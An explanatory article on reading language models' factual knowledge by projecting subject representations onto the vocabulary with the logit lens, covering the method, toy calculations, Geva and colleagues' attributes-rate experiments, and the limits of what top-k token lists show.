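# Reading a language model's factual knowledge from the top vocabulary tokens of its subject representations

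## How a vector inside a language model becomes a list of words

In vocabulary projection, a researcher takes a vector from partway through a language model, multiplies it by the matrix the model uses at the end to score words, and reads off the highest-scoring words. If the vector is the one the model has built for a name such as "Space Needle", those words are often related to the thing named, and researchers treat them as a sign of what the model knows about it. In this literature, the subject of a factual statement is the thing the statement is about, and an attribute is something true of the subject, such as the city a tower stands in.

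A few lines of code can turn the vector into a list of words, but working out what the list is evidence for takes much longer. It helps to start with where the vector comes from.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a paper on changing the facts in language models, includes the example of "The Space Needle", which becomes "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and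 colleagues, 2023) includes the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, which becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

The model replaces each token with a vector, a row of numbers whose length is the same throughout the model (1,600 in the largest GPT-2). It then sends the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that GPT-2. Each layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each part adds its output to the vector that came in:

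new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

Layers only add to the vector at a given position, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as the token's starting vector plus everything the sublayers have added so far.

Attention carries information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For the current position, a head computes one weight for every position it can access, takes a weighted mix of the (linearly transformed) vectors there, and adds the mix to the current stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the MLP as a kind of key-value memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern in the vector and the second writes the associated content back into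 the stream. So if the prompt never mentions Seattle but the vector for "Space Needle" comes to hold something about it, the MLPs are a natural place to look for the source.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the last position of the text and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, so the result is one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

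### Why the last token of the name

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When a head computes its weights, the model adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, and softmax turns that into a weight of exactly zero. If "The Space Needle" is split into the tokens The, Space, Need and le, the vector at Space depends only on The and Space, and would be the same if the text were about a space shuttle. The vector at le is the first that can draw on the whole name. Vectors at later positions can too, but they also take in the words that follow the name. Researchers therefore usually use the residual-stream vector at the last token of the name, after a stated layer, as the subject representation.

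Experiments support this choice. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, which tends to ruin the model's answer. The third run kept the noise but restored one clean vector, at one position and one layer, to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half the loss, even though that vector is far from where the model produces its answer.

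Geva and colleagues stopped the final position of the prompt from attending to any of the subject's tokens except one. When they blocked the subject's last token, the probability of the model's prediction typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent. When they left only that token open, the model usually still made the same prediction.

### From the vector to the list

The whole projection is

p = softmax(W_U norm(h))

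and in practice it goes like this:

1. Run a text containing the name through the model, and keep the vector h at the name's last token after the chosen layer.
2. Apply the model's own final normalisation to h. Depending on the model this is LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and then rescales it to a standard size, or RMSNorm, which only rescales.
3. Multiply by W_U. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector.
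4. Apply softmax, if probabilities are of interest. Softmax never changes the order, so the list itself does not need it.
5. Sort the vocabulary by score and keep the k highest tokens. This is the top-k list.

A person then usually reads the list and interprets it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vector whose top tokens are pancakes, coffee and bread, from which an observer would infer that the vector encodes something about breakfast. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no labelled data or training, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It can be used immediately on any vector of the right length.

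*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives this formula from the model's final output, which it writes as a middle-layer vector h plus the updates from all the remaining layers, normalised and then multiplied by W_U. Setting those updates to zero leaves the projection above. The list therefore shows what the model would output at this position if every later layer added nothing.

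Papers often omit the normalisation from the formula for brevity. This is harmless in an explanation, but omitting it from the actual computation can change the list, as the toy example below shows.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist named the technique the logit lens in 2020, while studying GPT-2. The model predicts the next token at every position in a text, and nostalgebraist decoded the vector at each layer to see how that prediction developed.

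The earliest layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses that were the right part of speech. A decent guess appeared somewhere in the middle layers, and the later layers refined it. In one passage, after the text "GPT-3, an aut", the intermediate guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to "oregressive", correctly completing "autoregressive". Belrose and colleagues conclude that the guesses converge roughly monotonically on the final answer.

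It is surprising that W_U can decode vectors from layer 20, because training fits it to the output of the final layer. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors after every layer. The vectors would still contain all the information, but the lens would return gibberish. nostalgebraist's explanation was that layers are unlikely to change coordinates when they add to a running total, and that weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) favours many small changes over a few big ones. Another observation fitted this explanation less well. The input token almost disappeared from the readings after the first layer, whereas the early layers should have resembled the input and shifted gradually towards the output.

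The assumption of a common coordinate system holds better in some models than in others. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens worked poorly on several models released after GPT-2. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top token was often just the input token. They also found that the lens systematically favours certain vocabulary items, even where its output is sensible. Later methods, including the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, apply a layer-specific correction before the projection.

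Researchers took a few years to extend the idea from predictions to subjects. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) generalised it by treating the state at any layer as if it were the last layer's output. In 2023, Geva and colleagues applied the projection to subject representations and measured the result with an attributes rate, the share of the top 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

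The formula is the same at the subject position, but its output has to be interpreted differently. In ordinary text, "The Space Needle" is most likely followed by "is" or a comma, and hardly ever by "Seattle", so a high score for "Seattle" at that position would be a mistake as a prediction of the next token. The score makes sense only if the middle layers add information about the subject to the vector for later positions to retrieve, as Geva and colleagues propose. They call the first step enrichment and the second extraction. But then the derivation about skipping the remaining layers no longer justifies reading the list as knowledge, and the justification has to be the empirical observation that the lists tend to contain related words. Their paper describes the projection as only an approximation of what the vectors encode, especially in early layers.

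### A four-token example

To work through the arithmetic by hand, suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a residual stream with four coordinates. Its vector at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" is h = (2, 1, −1, x), where x is left unspecified. This example ignores normalisation for now.

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.575 |
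| France | (0.5, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.212 |
| iron | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.212 |
| banana | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | −3 | 0.001 |

For Paris the dot product is 1×2 + 1×1 + 0×(−1) + 0×x = 3, and the other logits are calculated the same way. The exponentials of the four logits are about 20.09, 7.39, 7.39 and 0.05, which add up to 34.91. Dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The list looks like knowledge of the Eiffel Tower because it includes the tower's city, its country and the metal it is made of.

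Every row has a zero in the fourth place, so x contributes nothing to any logit, and the list is the same whether x is 0 or 1,000. The model could store the tower's height or its engineer's name in that coordinate, and later layers could use that information, but it would not appear in any top-k list.

Normalisation complicates this a little, because RMSNorm divides h by the root mean square of its entries, including x. At x = 0 the divisor is about 1.22 and Paris gets a probability of 0.53. At x = 10 the divisor is about 5.15, so all the logits shrink towards zero, and Paris falls to 0.34 while banana rises to 0.11. The order stays the same because every logit is divided by the same positive number. LayerNorm can change the order because it also subtracts the mean. At x = 6 the mean is 2, the vector becomes (0, −1, −3, 4) before rescaling, and iron ranks first with 0, ahead of Paris and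 France at −1 each. LayerNorm also removes a different part of the vector, since adding the same number to all four coordinates has no effect.

Real models have something close to x. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small, which maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. A standard decomposition sorts the 768 directions by how much the matrix scales them. The scaling drops sharply to nearly zero around direction 755, so the last dozen or so directions barely affect the logits. Some neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. Like x under RMSNorm, these neurons make the vector longer without directly changing the logits.

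*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses a broader version, the "dark space", which consists of the 5 per cent of directions with the weakest response. It cites Cancedda's earlier finding that the vector at the start-of-text token lies almost entirely in this space. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) shows that, ignoring normalisation, adding a vector δ to h changes the logits by exactly W_U δ. If W_U δ is tiny, δ barely changes the logits, however large it is inside the model. The logits therefore can't show how much a direction matters to the computation.

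### What a printed list leaves out

A top-k list in a paper is usually a row of words with no numbers attached. Several things have dropped out by then.

One is absolute probability. In the toy example Paris was in first place at 0.575 and still in first place at 0.34. With a real vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a perfectly flat distribution gives each token about 0.00002, so the top token could sit at a fraction of one per cent and still head the list. There is also no way for the list to come out empty. A vector of random noise has a top ten as well, and a row of words gives no hint of whether the model was confident or close to indifferent. (Even the probabilities need care. They describe a hypothetical next token at that position, which is a poor stand-in for how firmly the model holds a fact about the subject.)

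The choice of k affects which attributes the list appears to show. At k = 1 the toy list contains only the city. At k = 2 France and iron are tied for the remaining place, and whichever one the sorting routine puts first becomes the tower's second "attribute". *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which uses the lens to check whether a model's correct output is already present at earlier layers, reports results for k = 1, 5 and 10. Geva and colleagues use 50 for subjects. In a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, a token at rank 500 outscores 99 per cent of the alternatives but appears in none of these lists. Absence from a top-k list is therefore weak evidence that the vector lacks the information. A larger k includes more tokens, but also gives more of them the chance to look relevant by luck.

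Raw lists contain many function words and word fragments, which authors often remove before printing. Geva and colleagues say that the layer-by-layer examples in their appendix leave out stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") and sub-word tokens. This is reasonable, because a reader learns nothing from a fragment like "le", but it hides how much probability the removed tokens had. If the toy vocabulary had a fifth token, "the", with the row (1.5, 1, 0, 0), its logit would be 4, it would take 61 per cent of the probability, and Paris would fall from 0.575 to 0.224. With "the" filtered out, the printed list would still be Paris, France, iron. A reader cannot tell whether the third word on a filtered list was third or thirtieth in the model's own ranking.

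Filtering out fragments also affects some subjects more than others. An attribute that is a single token can appear in full, but one that the tokenizer splits can appear only as a fragment, which the filter may well remove.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose Seattle turns up in the top-k list for "Space Needle". Someone reporting this might mean any of the following.

1. The token Seattle is readable from the vector.
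2. The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle is stored in the model's weights.
3. The model uses what is in the vector when it answers a question about where the Space Needle is.
4. The model would state that the Space Needle is in Seattle if someone asked.

Only readability follows from the list itself, and it holds only for the layer, the lens and the k in question.

A related word in the list does not show that the model stores the fact, since the prompt may have supplied the word. If the text runs "Seattle's famous Space Needle", attention can copy Seattle into the vector from a few tokens back, and the list would look the same in a model trained on no text about the tower. Running the name with no context removes that possibility. A more demanding test is to edit the weights. Meng and colleagues altered one matrix in one middle-layer MLP so that the model would associate the Space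 Needle with Paris. On 10,000 facts from a question-answering benchmark, edits of this kind raised GPT-2 XL's agreement with the target answers from 22.2 per cent to 99.8 per cent. But ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6 per cent, so producing the new answer does not prove that the edit was made where the old one was stored. As Geva and colleagues summarise it, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that an edit can change a fact from locations other than the ones where tracing methods suggest the model stores it. When the name alone brings up a fact, it is fairly safe to conclude that the fact is somewhere in the weights, but its exact location is much less clear.

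The list doesn't show whether the model uses the information in the vector. Barez and colleagues state that decoded tokens show at most what someone could recover from the vector, and that a model can carry information that no later layer uses. The appropriate test is a causal intervention, which means changing the vector, or cutting it off, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the prompt's final position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60 per cent. This shows that the model uses something from those positions, but not that it uses the word on the list. An experimenter would have to remove or swap the Seattle component alone to test that, and even then an unchanged output would be ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information in more than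 one place.

A vector can evidently also have a large effect on a model's output while producing an uninformative list of words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studies function vectors, which push a model towards performing a particular task when a researcher adds them to its residual stream. The logit lens fails to decode these vectors.

This matters because researchers have already drawn ambitious conclusions from lens readings. *MicroLens* (2026) mentions the conclusions that multilingual models pass through English before producing other languages, and that models work out the intermediate step of a two-step question internally. It introduces a viewer in which every reading is editable, so a researcher can change the vector behind a word and see whether anything later in the model changes.

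Finally, what a model states depends on the question, its instructions and all the layers after the one being read. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which lens projections contained information that the model had been explicitly instructed not to reveal and did not state. Encoded information can also be missing from the answer without such instructions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) follows models through character-counting tasks, such as counting how many times a letter occurs in a word, and finds that the correct count is encoded at earlier layers and then suppressed at later ones. Reading the vector at the right middle layer would therefore suggest that the model will answer correctly when its final answer is wrong.

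## Iron Man and Sukarno: counting a subject's attributes in its top tokens

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must combine the company's name with the words "owned by" somewhere between its first and last layers. In 2023, Geva and colleagues investigated where this happens. Their blocking experiments had shown that important information leaves the subject's position in the middle and upper layers, so they next projected the vector at that point onto the vocabulary and examined the top tokens.

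The researchers used the 48-layer GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The queries came from CounterFact, a set of factual statements that Meng and colleagues built for their editing work. For each model, the researchers kept a sample of queries that it answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. An answer counted as correct if the next token was correct, so "Wash" was enough for "Washington".

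### Six published lists

The paper lists example tokens for six subjects, taken from layer 40 of GPT-2 and layer 22 of GPT-J. For Iron Man, the GPT-2 tokens were 3, 2, Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, comics, suit, armor, Tony, Mark, Stark and 2020.

Most of these tokens are easy to connect with the character. Tony Stark is the man in the suit, Marvel publishes the comics, and Ultron is an enemy of the Avengers, Stark's team. The two numbers at the front, 2 and 3, are very plausible next tokens after "Iron Man" in ordinary text, since *Iron Man 2* and *Iron Man 3* are films. The same may be true of 2020, since Marvel has used *Iron Man 2020* as a comic title. So the list probably mixes next-token predictions with words about the subject. "Mark" is harder to place, because Stark numbers his suits Mark I, Mark II and so on, but Mark is also a common first name.

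GPT-J's list for Chromecast, Google's streaming device, was device, Audio, video, Wireless, HDMI, USB, Google, Android, technology and 2016. This reads as a decent description to someone who already knows that Google makes the device, that it plugs into a television's HDMI port, and that it draws power over USB. The tokens alone don't show how Google, HDMI or USB relates to the device. The year is also ambiguous, because the first Chromecast came out in 2013 and a later version, the Chromecast Ultra, came out in 2016.

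The other lists mostly show what kind of thing the subject is and give fewer particulars. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's printed tokens include football, NFL, quarterback and retired, but not San Francisco, whose team he won four Super Bowls with. For the pianist and composer Ferruccio Busoni, they include music, piano, composition and violin, but not Italy. GPT-2's list for the Roman Republic includes Rome, Caesar and Augustus, the first emperor, whose rule marks the republic's end. The lists show only a few words from a long ranking, so the missing ones may be only slightly further down.

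### Sukarno and Thailand

Sukarno was the first president of Indonesia, from 1945 to 1967. GPT-2's list for him was Indonesia, Buddhist, Thailand, government, Museum, Palace, Bangkok and Jakarta.

Sukarno's top tokens include two countries, Indonesia and Thailand, and their capitals, Jakarta and Bangkok. Sukarno never governed Thailand, and he was a Muslim, not a Buddhist. Someone who had never heard of him could reasonably conclude from the tokens that he had something to do with government in Southeast Asia, but would have only their order to help choose between the two countries. If the printed order follows the scores, it doesn't consistently favor either country, since Indonesia ranks above Thailand but Jakarta ranks below Bangkok.

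Thailand could be among the top tokens for several reasons. One is that words that occur in similar contexts, such as the names of neighbouring countries, tend to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix. Suppose the rows for Indonesia and Thailand have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8. A vector that points along the Indonesia row then gives Thailand 80 per cent of Indonesia's logit, even though the vector holds nothing specifically about Thailand. If Jakarta's row has the same length but a cosine similarity of only 0.7 with Indonesia's, Thailand outranks Jakarta.

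Two other explanations fit the same list of tokens. GPT-2's vector for Sukarno may really mix him up with Thai subjects, perhaps because his name begins like Sukhothai, an old Thai kingdom, or Sukhumvit, a long road in Bangkok. Or the association may be accurate but uninteresting, since an Indonesian president has plenty of dealings with a nearby country.

Even the correct words do not show how they relate to the subject. Sukarno governed and died in Jakarta but was born in Surabaya, so "Jakarta" supports the false claim "Sukarno came from Jakarta" as much as the true claim "Sukarno died in Jakarta". GPT-2 presumably answered the CounterFact query about Sukarno correctly, because the sample contained only correct answers. The high score for "Thailand" therefore evidently did not stop the model from getting at least one fact about him right.

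### Mark Messier and iPod Classic, layer by layer

In an appendix, Geva and colleagues followed two subjects through three layers of each model. These are some of the tokens they printed, in their order:

| Model and layer | Mark Messier | iPod Classic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 25 | Jr, Sr, era, senior, Clarence, Architects | Edition, Ribbon, Series, Mini, Card, Cube |
| GPT-2, 35 | Hockey, NHL, Rangers, Canucks, Islanders, Leafs, Oilers | iPod, Bluetooth, Apple, iPhone, iOS, Android |
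| GPT-2, 40 | NHL, Canucks, retired, Toronto, Islanders, Leafs, jersey, Oilers | iPod, headphone, Bluetooth, Apple, iOS, audio |
| GPT-J, 13 | Jr, Archives, ice, ring, age, career | Series, device, Apple, iPod, Music, style |
| GPT-J, 17 | hockey, NHL, Canadian, Archives, Toronto | Series, model, device, Music, Archives, interface |
| GPT-J, 22 | NHL, National, hockey, Foundation, Award, http | iPod, Music, song, iPhone, Apple, review |

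Messier is a retired Canadian hockey player, but at layer 25, more than halfway through GPT-2, hardly anything in his list relates to hockey. It includes "Jr" and "Sr", which could follow almost any man's name. The list for iPod Classic at that layer is similar. It includes "Edition", "Series" and "Mini", which could all plausibly follow "Classic" whatever comes before it. At layer 35, Messier's list includes his sport and league, and the list for iPod Classic includes its manufacturer.

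The details are less reliable than the general impression. At layer 35, the full printed list for Messier includes six hockey teams or hockey cities: Rangers, Canucks, Islanders, Leafs, Montreal and Oilers. He played for three of them, the Rangers, the Canucks and the Oilers. At layer 40, the printed list no longer includes the Rangers but still includes the Islanders and the Leafs. GPT-2's list for the iPod Classic includes "Bluetooth" and "iOS" at layers 35 and 40, which fit a generic Apple device better than the iPod Classic, which had neither.

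Attributes can also drop out of the lists and return at later layers. In GPT-J, "Apple" is among the tokens printed for the iPod at layer 13, missing at layer 17 and back at layer 22. A researcher who looked only at layer 17 might conclude that the model had not yet connected the iPod with Apple.

Some of the apparent richness of these lists comes from repeated words. GPT-J's list for Messier at layer 17 includes both "Hockey" and "hockey", and "ice" with and without a leading space, because each variant is a separate token. The iPod's list includes "iPod", which adds little information because it is part of the subject's own name.

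### The attributes rate

Six good-looking lists could be six lucky picks. To measure the tendency across the whole sample, Geva and colleagues needed some way to decide whether a token has to do with a subject. They ruled out human ratings, because people agree poorly about how related two words are, especially when the words are different parts of speech. Instead they used Wikipedia. For a subject s, the procedure was:

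1. Search a copy of English Wikipedia from October 2021 for the subject's name and take 100 paragraphs. The search used BM25, a standard ranking formula that favours passages where the query's words occur often and gives rarer words more weight.
2. Keep only paragraphs that have the exact name in their text or in the title of their page or section. Without this step, a search for "2020 Summer Olympics" could bring back paragraphs about 2004. On average, 58.1 paragraphs per subject survived for GPT-2's sample and 54.3 for GPT-J's.
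3. Split the paragraphs into the model's own tokens. Remove duplicates, stopwords and tokens of fewer than three characters. The result is the candidate set A, with an average of 1,154.4 tokens for GPT-2 and 1,073.1 for GPT-J.
4. Project the subject representation at the chosen layer and take T, the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
5. Compute the attributes rate, 100 × |T ∩ A| / |T|.

If 20 of the 50 tokens are in the candidate set, the rate is 40 per cent.

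The attributes rate can count tokens that are not attributes of the subject, because a token gets into A by occurring near the subject's name, whether or not it is true of the subject. Paragraphs about Messier's career are bound to mention opponents, so the Islanders and the Leafs almost certainly count as hits. A single paragraph about a state visit would be enough to make Bangkok a hit for Sukarno. The rate also counts as misses some tokens that a person would accept. The "3" and "2" in Iron Man's list are too short to be in any candidate set, and so is "AD" in the list for the Roman Republic. The rate is best understood as the share of the list that would fit in an encyclopaedia article about the subject.

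The average rate at the last token of the name rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent in both models, or about 25 tokens out of 50. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rates at the first token of the name, the token just after the name and the last token of the prompt.

### How high is 50 per cent?

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and an average candidate set has about 1,154, so as a rough baseline, a token picked at random is in the set 2.3 per cent of the time. Fifty random picks would produce 1.15 hits on average, and five or more hits less than one time in a hundred. For GPT-J, the chance of a hit on a single pick is about 2.1 per cent. A hit rate of 50 per cent is more than twenty times what chance would give.

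But this standard is too easy to meet. Much of a model's vocabulary consists of word fragments, bits of computer code and rare names that hardly any Wikipedia paragraph contains, while the candidate sets are full of ordinary English. The stopword filter does not change this much, because its list, taken from the Python language-processing toolkit NLTK, has fewer than 200 function words and omits words such as "first" and "also". If a vector's top 50 included ten words common enough to occur in nearly every long article, its rate would be 20 per cent for any subject.

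The chance rate also depends on which tokens the random pick can come from. The published procedure describes filters for the Wikipedia tokens. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) also filtered the top 50 tokens before counting the overlap. When both sets are filtered, the random pick should come only from tokens that can pass the filter. If half of GPT-2's vocabulary can pass, the chance rate doubles to 4.6 per cent.

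A third problem is that a list can score well just by matching the subject's category. One could test for this by scoring Messier's list against the candidate set of another hockey player, such as Brett Hull. NHL, hockey, retired and jersey would presumably still be hits. If players' lists scored 50 per cent against their own candidate sets and 40 per cent against those of other players in the same sport, most of the score would reflect the sport rather than the individual player. Geva and colleagues compared the subject representation with other positions and with earlier stages of the same name, but not with other subjects of the same kind.

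For the earlier stage, the researchers used the name before any layer had processed it. Each token starts as a fixed vector, its embedding, which can go through the same projection. The average rate was 19.3 per cent in GPT-2 and 28.6 per cent in GPT-J when they took the best-scoring token in each name, and 4.1 and 11.5 per cent when they averaged a name's embeddings into a single vector.

These numbers are much more informative than the random draw. In GPT-J, the most helpful single token of a name already gets more than half of the way to the final rate, so the layers improve on the best embedding by less than a factor of two, far below the factor of twenty. For "Roman Republic", for example, "Roman" by itself should bring up Rome and Caesar. This baseline is a little too high, because picking the best token requires knowing the scores. The averaged embedding is a weaker baseline, since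 there is no reason to expect the mean of the vectors for "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" to represent anything in particular, including the Italian sprinter they name.

### Removing the updates

If the related words do not come from the embeddings, they must come from the updates that the layers add to the residual stream. To measure how much attention and the MLPs each contributed, Geva and colleagues set either the attention updates or the MLP updates at the subject's last token to zero in ten consecutive layers and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then projected the vector at layer 40 of GPT-2, where the attributes rate is normally high, and recalculated the rate. They repeated this with the ten-layer window in different places.

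Removing early MLP updates cut the rate by about 88 per cent on average, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30 per cent. From a starting rate of 50 per cent, that would leave about three related tokens in the top 50 without the early MLP updates, and at least seventeen without a block of attention updates. GPT-J showed a similar pattern at layer 22, as did GPT-2 at other layers after the removed block.

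This is the main evidence for enrichment, and it fits the view of MLPs as key-value memories. Attention still matters, because an MLP at the position of "Man" can respond to "Iron" only if attention has already carried information about that word to that position. Removing attention from ten consecutive layers apparently leaves enough other layers for this to happen.

Zeroing the early MLP updates also changes everything that later layers compute from them, so the 88 per cent figure does not show that the early MLPs write 88 per cent of the related words into the vector themselves. Messier's lists suggest that a good deal happens in later layers. The words at layer 25 of GPT-2 have almost nothing to do with hockey, even though that layer comes long after the early MLPs. Either the early MLPs add something that later layers turn into readable hockey words, or the words are already in the vector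 at layer 25 in a form that the logit lens cannot decode.

Zeroing the MLP updates is also a crude intervention, because in normal operation no vector goes through ten layers without one. If the early MLPs also keep the vector in a general form that later layers can process, removing their updates could ruin the list for reasons that have little to do with facts. The attention knockouts partly test this, since they remove the same number of updates and do much less damage, but the two kinds of update may differ in size. A less disruptive experiment would replace each MLP update with its average over many subjects, which would keep the general form and remove only what is specific to the name.

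Another appendix looks at the content of the MLP updates directly. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of its second matrix:

m = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_n v_n

The columns v are the same for every input, and only the weights c depend on the text. The researchers took the 100 columns with the largest contributions in each of GPT-2's first 20 layers and projected them to the vocabulary. For Brett Hull, a column in layer 4 gave tokens such as League, Hockey, ESPN and NHL. For Leonard Bernstein, another column in the same layer gave violin, opera, composer and Symphony. For the video game *Yakuza 2*, a column in layer 2 gave Arcade, Wii, Sega (the game's publisher) and Sonic.

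Most of these columns are very general. The one for Hull would suit any hockey player and many other athletes. For Mark Walters, an English footballer, a column in layer 10 gave midfielder and striker, which are right, along with touchdowns, rebounds and playoffs, which belong to other sports. The published lists also seem to capture a subject's category better than its particulars. A precise fact could still come from a combination of many general columns, so the examples do not rule out that the early layers hold specific knowledge. The examples are also hand-picked from 2,000 lists per subject, with 100 columns in each of 20 layers. Geva and colleagues say only that they could identify such cases, and leave counting them to future work.

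The division of labour between MLPs and attention may depend partly on the models they chose. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar knockouts, five layers at a time, on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most of the GPT models, blocking early MLPs again caused the large drop. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention also did serious damage, and they conclude that early attention contributes more than the MLPs in those models. LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion parameters depended on early attention, but the 1-billion-parameter version did not, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

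Their measure was slightly different, so comparing the numbers directly would be unwise. They collected the model's top 50 output tokens and counted a token as a hit if it was similar in meaning to a Wikipedia candidate, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the two words' vectors in a separate model. This includes synonyms that exact matching would miss, but it may also include words that are merely close to a right answer, as Thailand is in Sukarno's list.

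### A lens that works better in later layers

The attributes rate could instead be rising because the logit lens reads later layers better. The lens uses a matrix that training fitted to the final layer, so it should read layer 40 better than layer 10. The rate would then rise even if the vector contained all the words about Messier from the start.

Geva and colleagues raise this objection but answer that it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the rate is low at the embeddings and keeps increasing in the last few layers, where the lens is a better approximation.

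The low starting point is weak evidence, since early readings would also be low if the objection were right. It carries some weight in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the end, so the lens should be able to read an embedding to some extent. The increase in the last few layers is stronger evidence. If the lens is accurate at the start and end of those layers, the vector itself must have changed. But enrichment is supposed to happen in the early and middle layers, and this change is near the top of the model. By the last layers, the vector at the subject's position is also being prepared for predicting the next word of the text, which may bring in related words independently of enrichment.

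Two other results in the same study answer the objection better than the reply does. In the knockouts, the intact and damaged vectors both come from layer 40 and are read with the same lens, so a lens that improves with depth cannot explain the difference between them. The lens could still read the damaged vector badly because that vector is so unusual. The second result is that the rate is higher at the last token of the name than at other positions in the same layer.

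Another test does not use the subject's top tokens, so its result does not depend on how well the lens reads layer 10. The researchers took the subject's vectors from an early layer and fed them to the attention sublayers of later layers in place of the normal ones. They then checked how often the top token of an attention update at the end of the prompt was the model's final answer. With early subject vectors, this happened up to 50 per cent less often. Doing the same to the rest of the prompt had a weaker effect. Later attention therefore depends on something that the subject's vector acquires after the early layer.

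Together, these results make it unlikely that the curve reflects only better reading, but they do not show how much of it reflects enrichment. A change from 15 to 45 per cent between two layers might be mostly enrichment or mostly better reading, and the logit lens alone cannot separate the two. For the same reason, the layer at which a word first enters the list is a poor estimate of the layer at which the model first has the information.

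### Filtered lists and correct answers

The researchers selected both the subjects to show and the tokens to keep for each one. The fragment "Antiqu" in the Roman Republic's list suggests that they filtered the main examples less strictly than the layer-by-layer ones. Each list has 8 to 14 tokens left after filtering.

How much a filter removes depends heavily on the model. When Rohweder and colleagues applied theirs to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,663 of the top-50 lists had no tokens left, and they assigned those lists a rate of zero. In Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, this happened to only one list. A researcher who printed only the surviving words from Pythia, for subjects that had any, would badly misrepresent what the lens usually returns for that model.

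The restriction to correct answers makes sense for a study of how models recall facts, because a wrong answer might not involve recall, but a correct answer might not involve it either. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where she was born, or only that her name sounds Swedish.

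They searched the 1,209 CounterFact queries that GPT-2 answers correctly for shortcuts of this kind. In one check, they gave the model the name with the words "is a common name in the following country" and checked whether the same answer was among its top ten tokens. By their criteria, 510 answers probably relied on such heuristics and 478 on exact recall. In 365 cases, the subject had so few Wikipedia page views that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. (Some queries belong to more than one group.) They could not identify lucky guesses, because that requires several phrasings of each question and CounterFact has only one.

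A list can therefore get a high attributes rate even when the model has no knowledge of the individual. If a Swedish-sounding name is enough to bring Sweden and Stockholm to the top, both words will probably appear in the Wikipedia paragraphs about a real Swedish person, and both will count. The mixture also affects the causal results. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the attention-blocking experiment on facts that GPT-2 appeared to recall exactly, blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80 per cent, compared with up to 60 per cent in the original study. With invented names, where the model could only be using a heuristic, blocking it made little difference.

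A correct answer does not show that the listed tokens are correct either. The model had to get only one token right, while the rate covers 50 tokens that may be unrelated to the question. The answer did not have to be among those 50. In the cases where attention heads carried it to the end of the prompt, its average rank in the subject's projection was about 1,000.

The study included only subjects about which the model answered correctly, so the 2023 results don't show whether a high attributes rate is a sign that the model knows a given fact. It would be a useful sign if the lists for subjects with wrong answers scored 20 per cent, but not if they also scored close to 50.

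## Recalled answers that are missing from the top of the list

A language model can correctly answer a question about a subject even when the answer is far down the list of tokens projected from the subject's representation. In experiments by Geva and colleagues, the answers that attention heads extracted from the subject's position had an average rank of 999.5 in that list.

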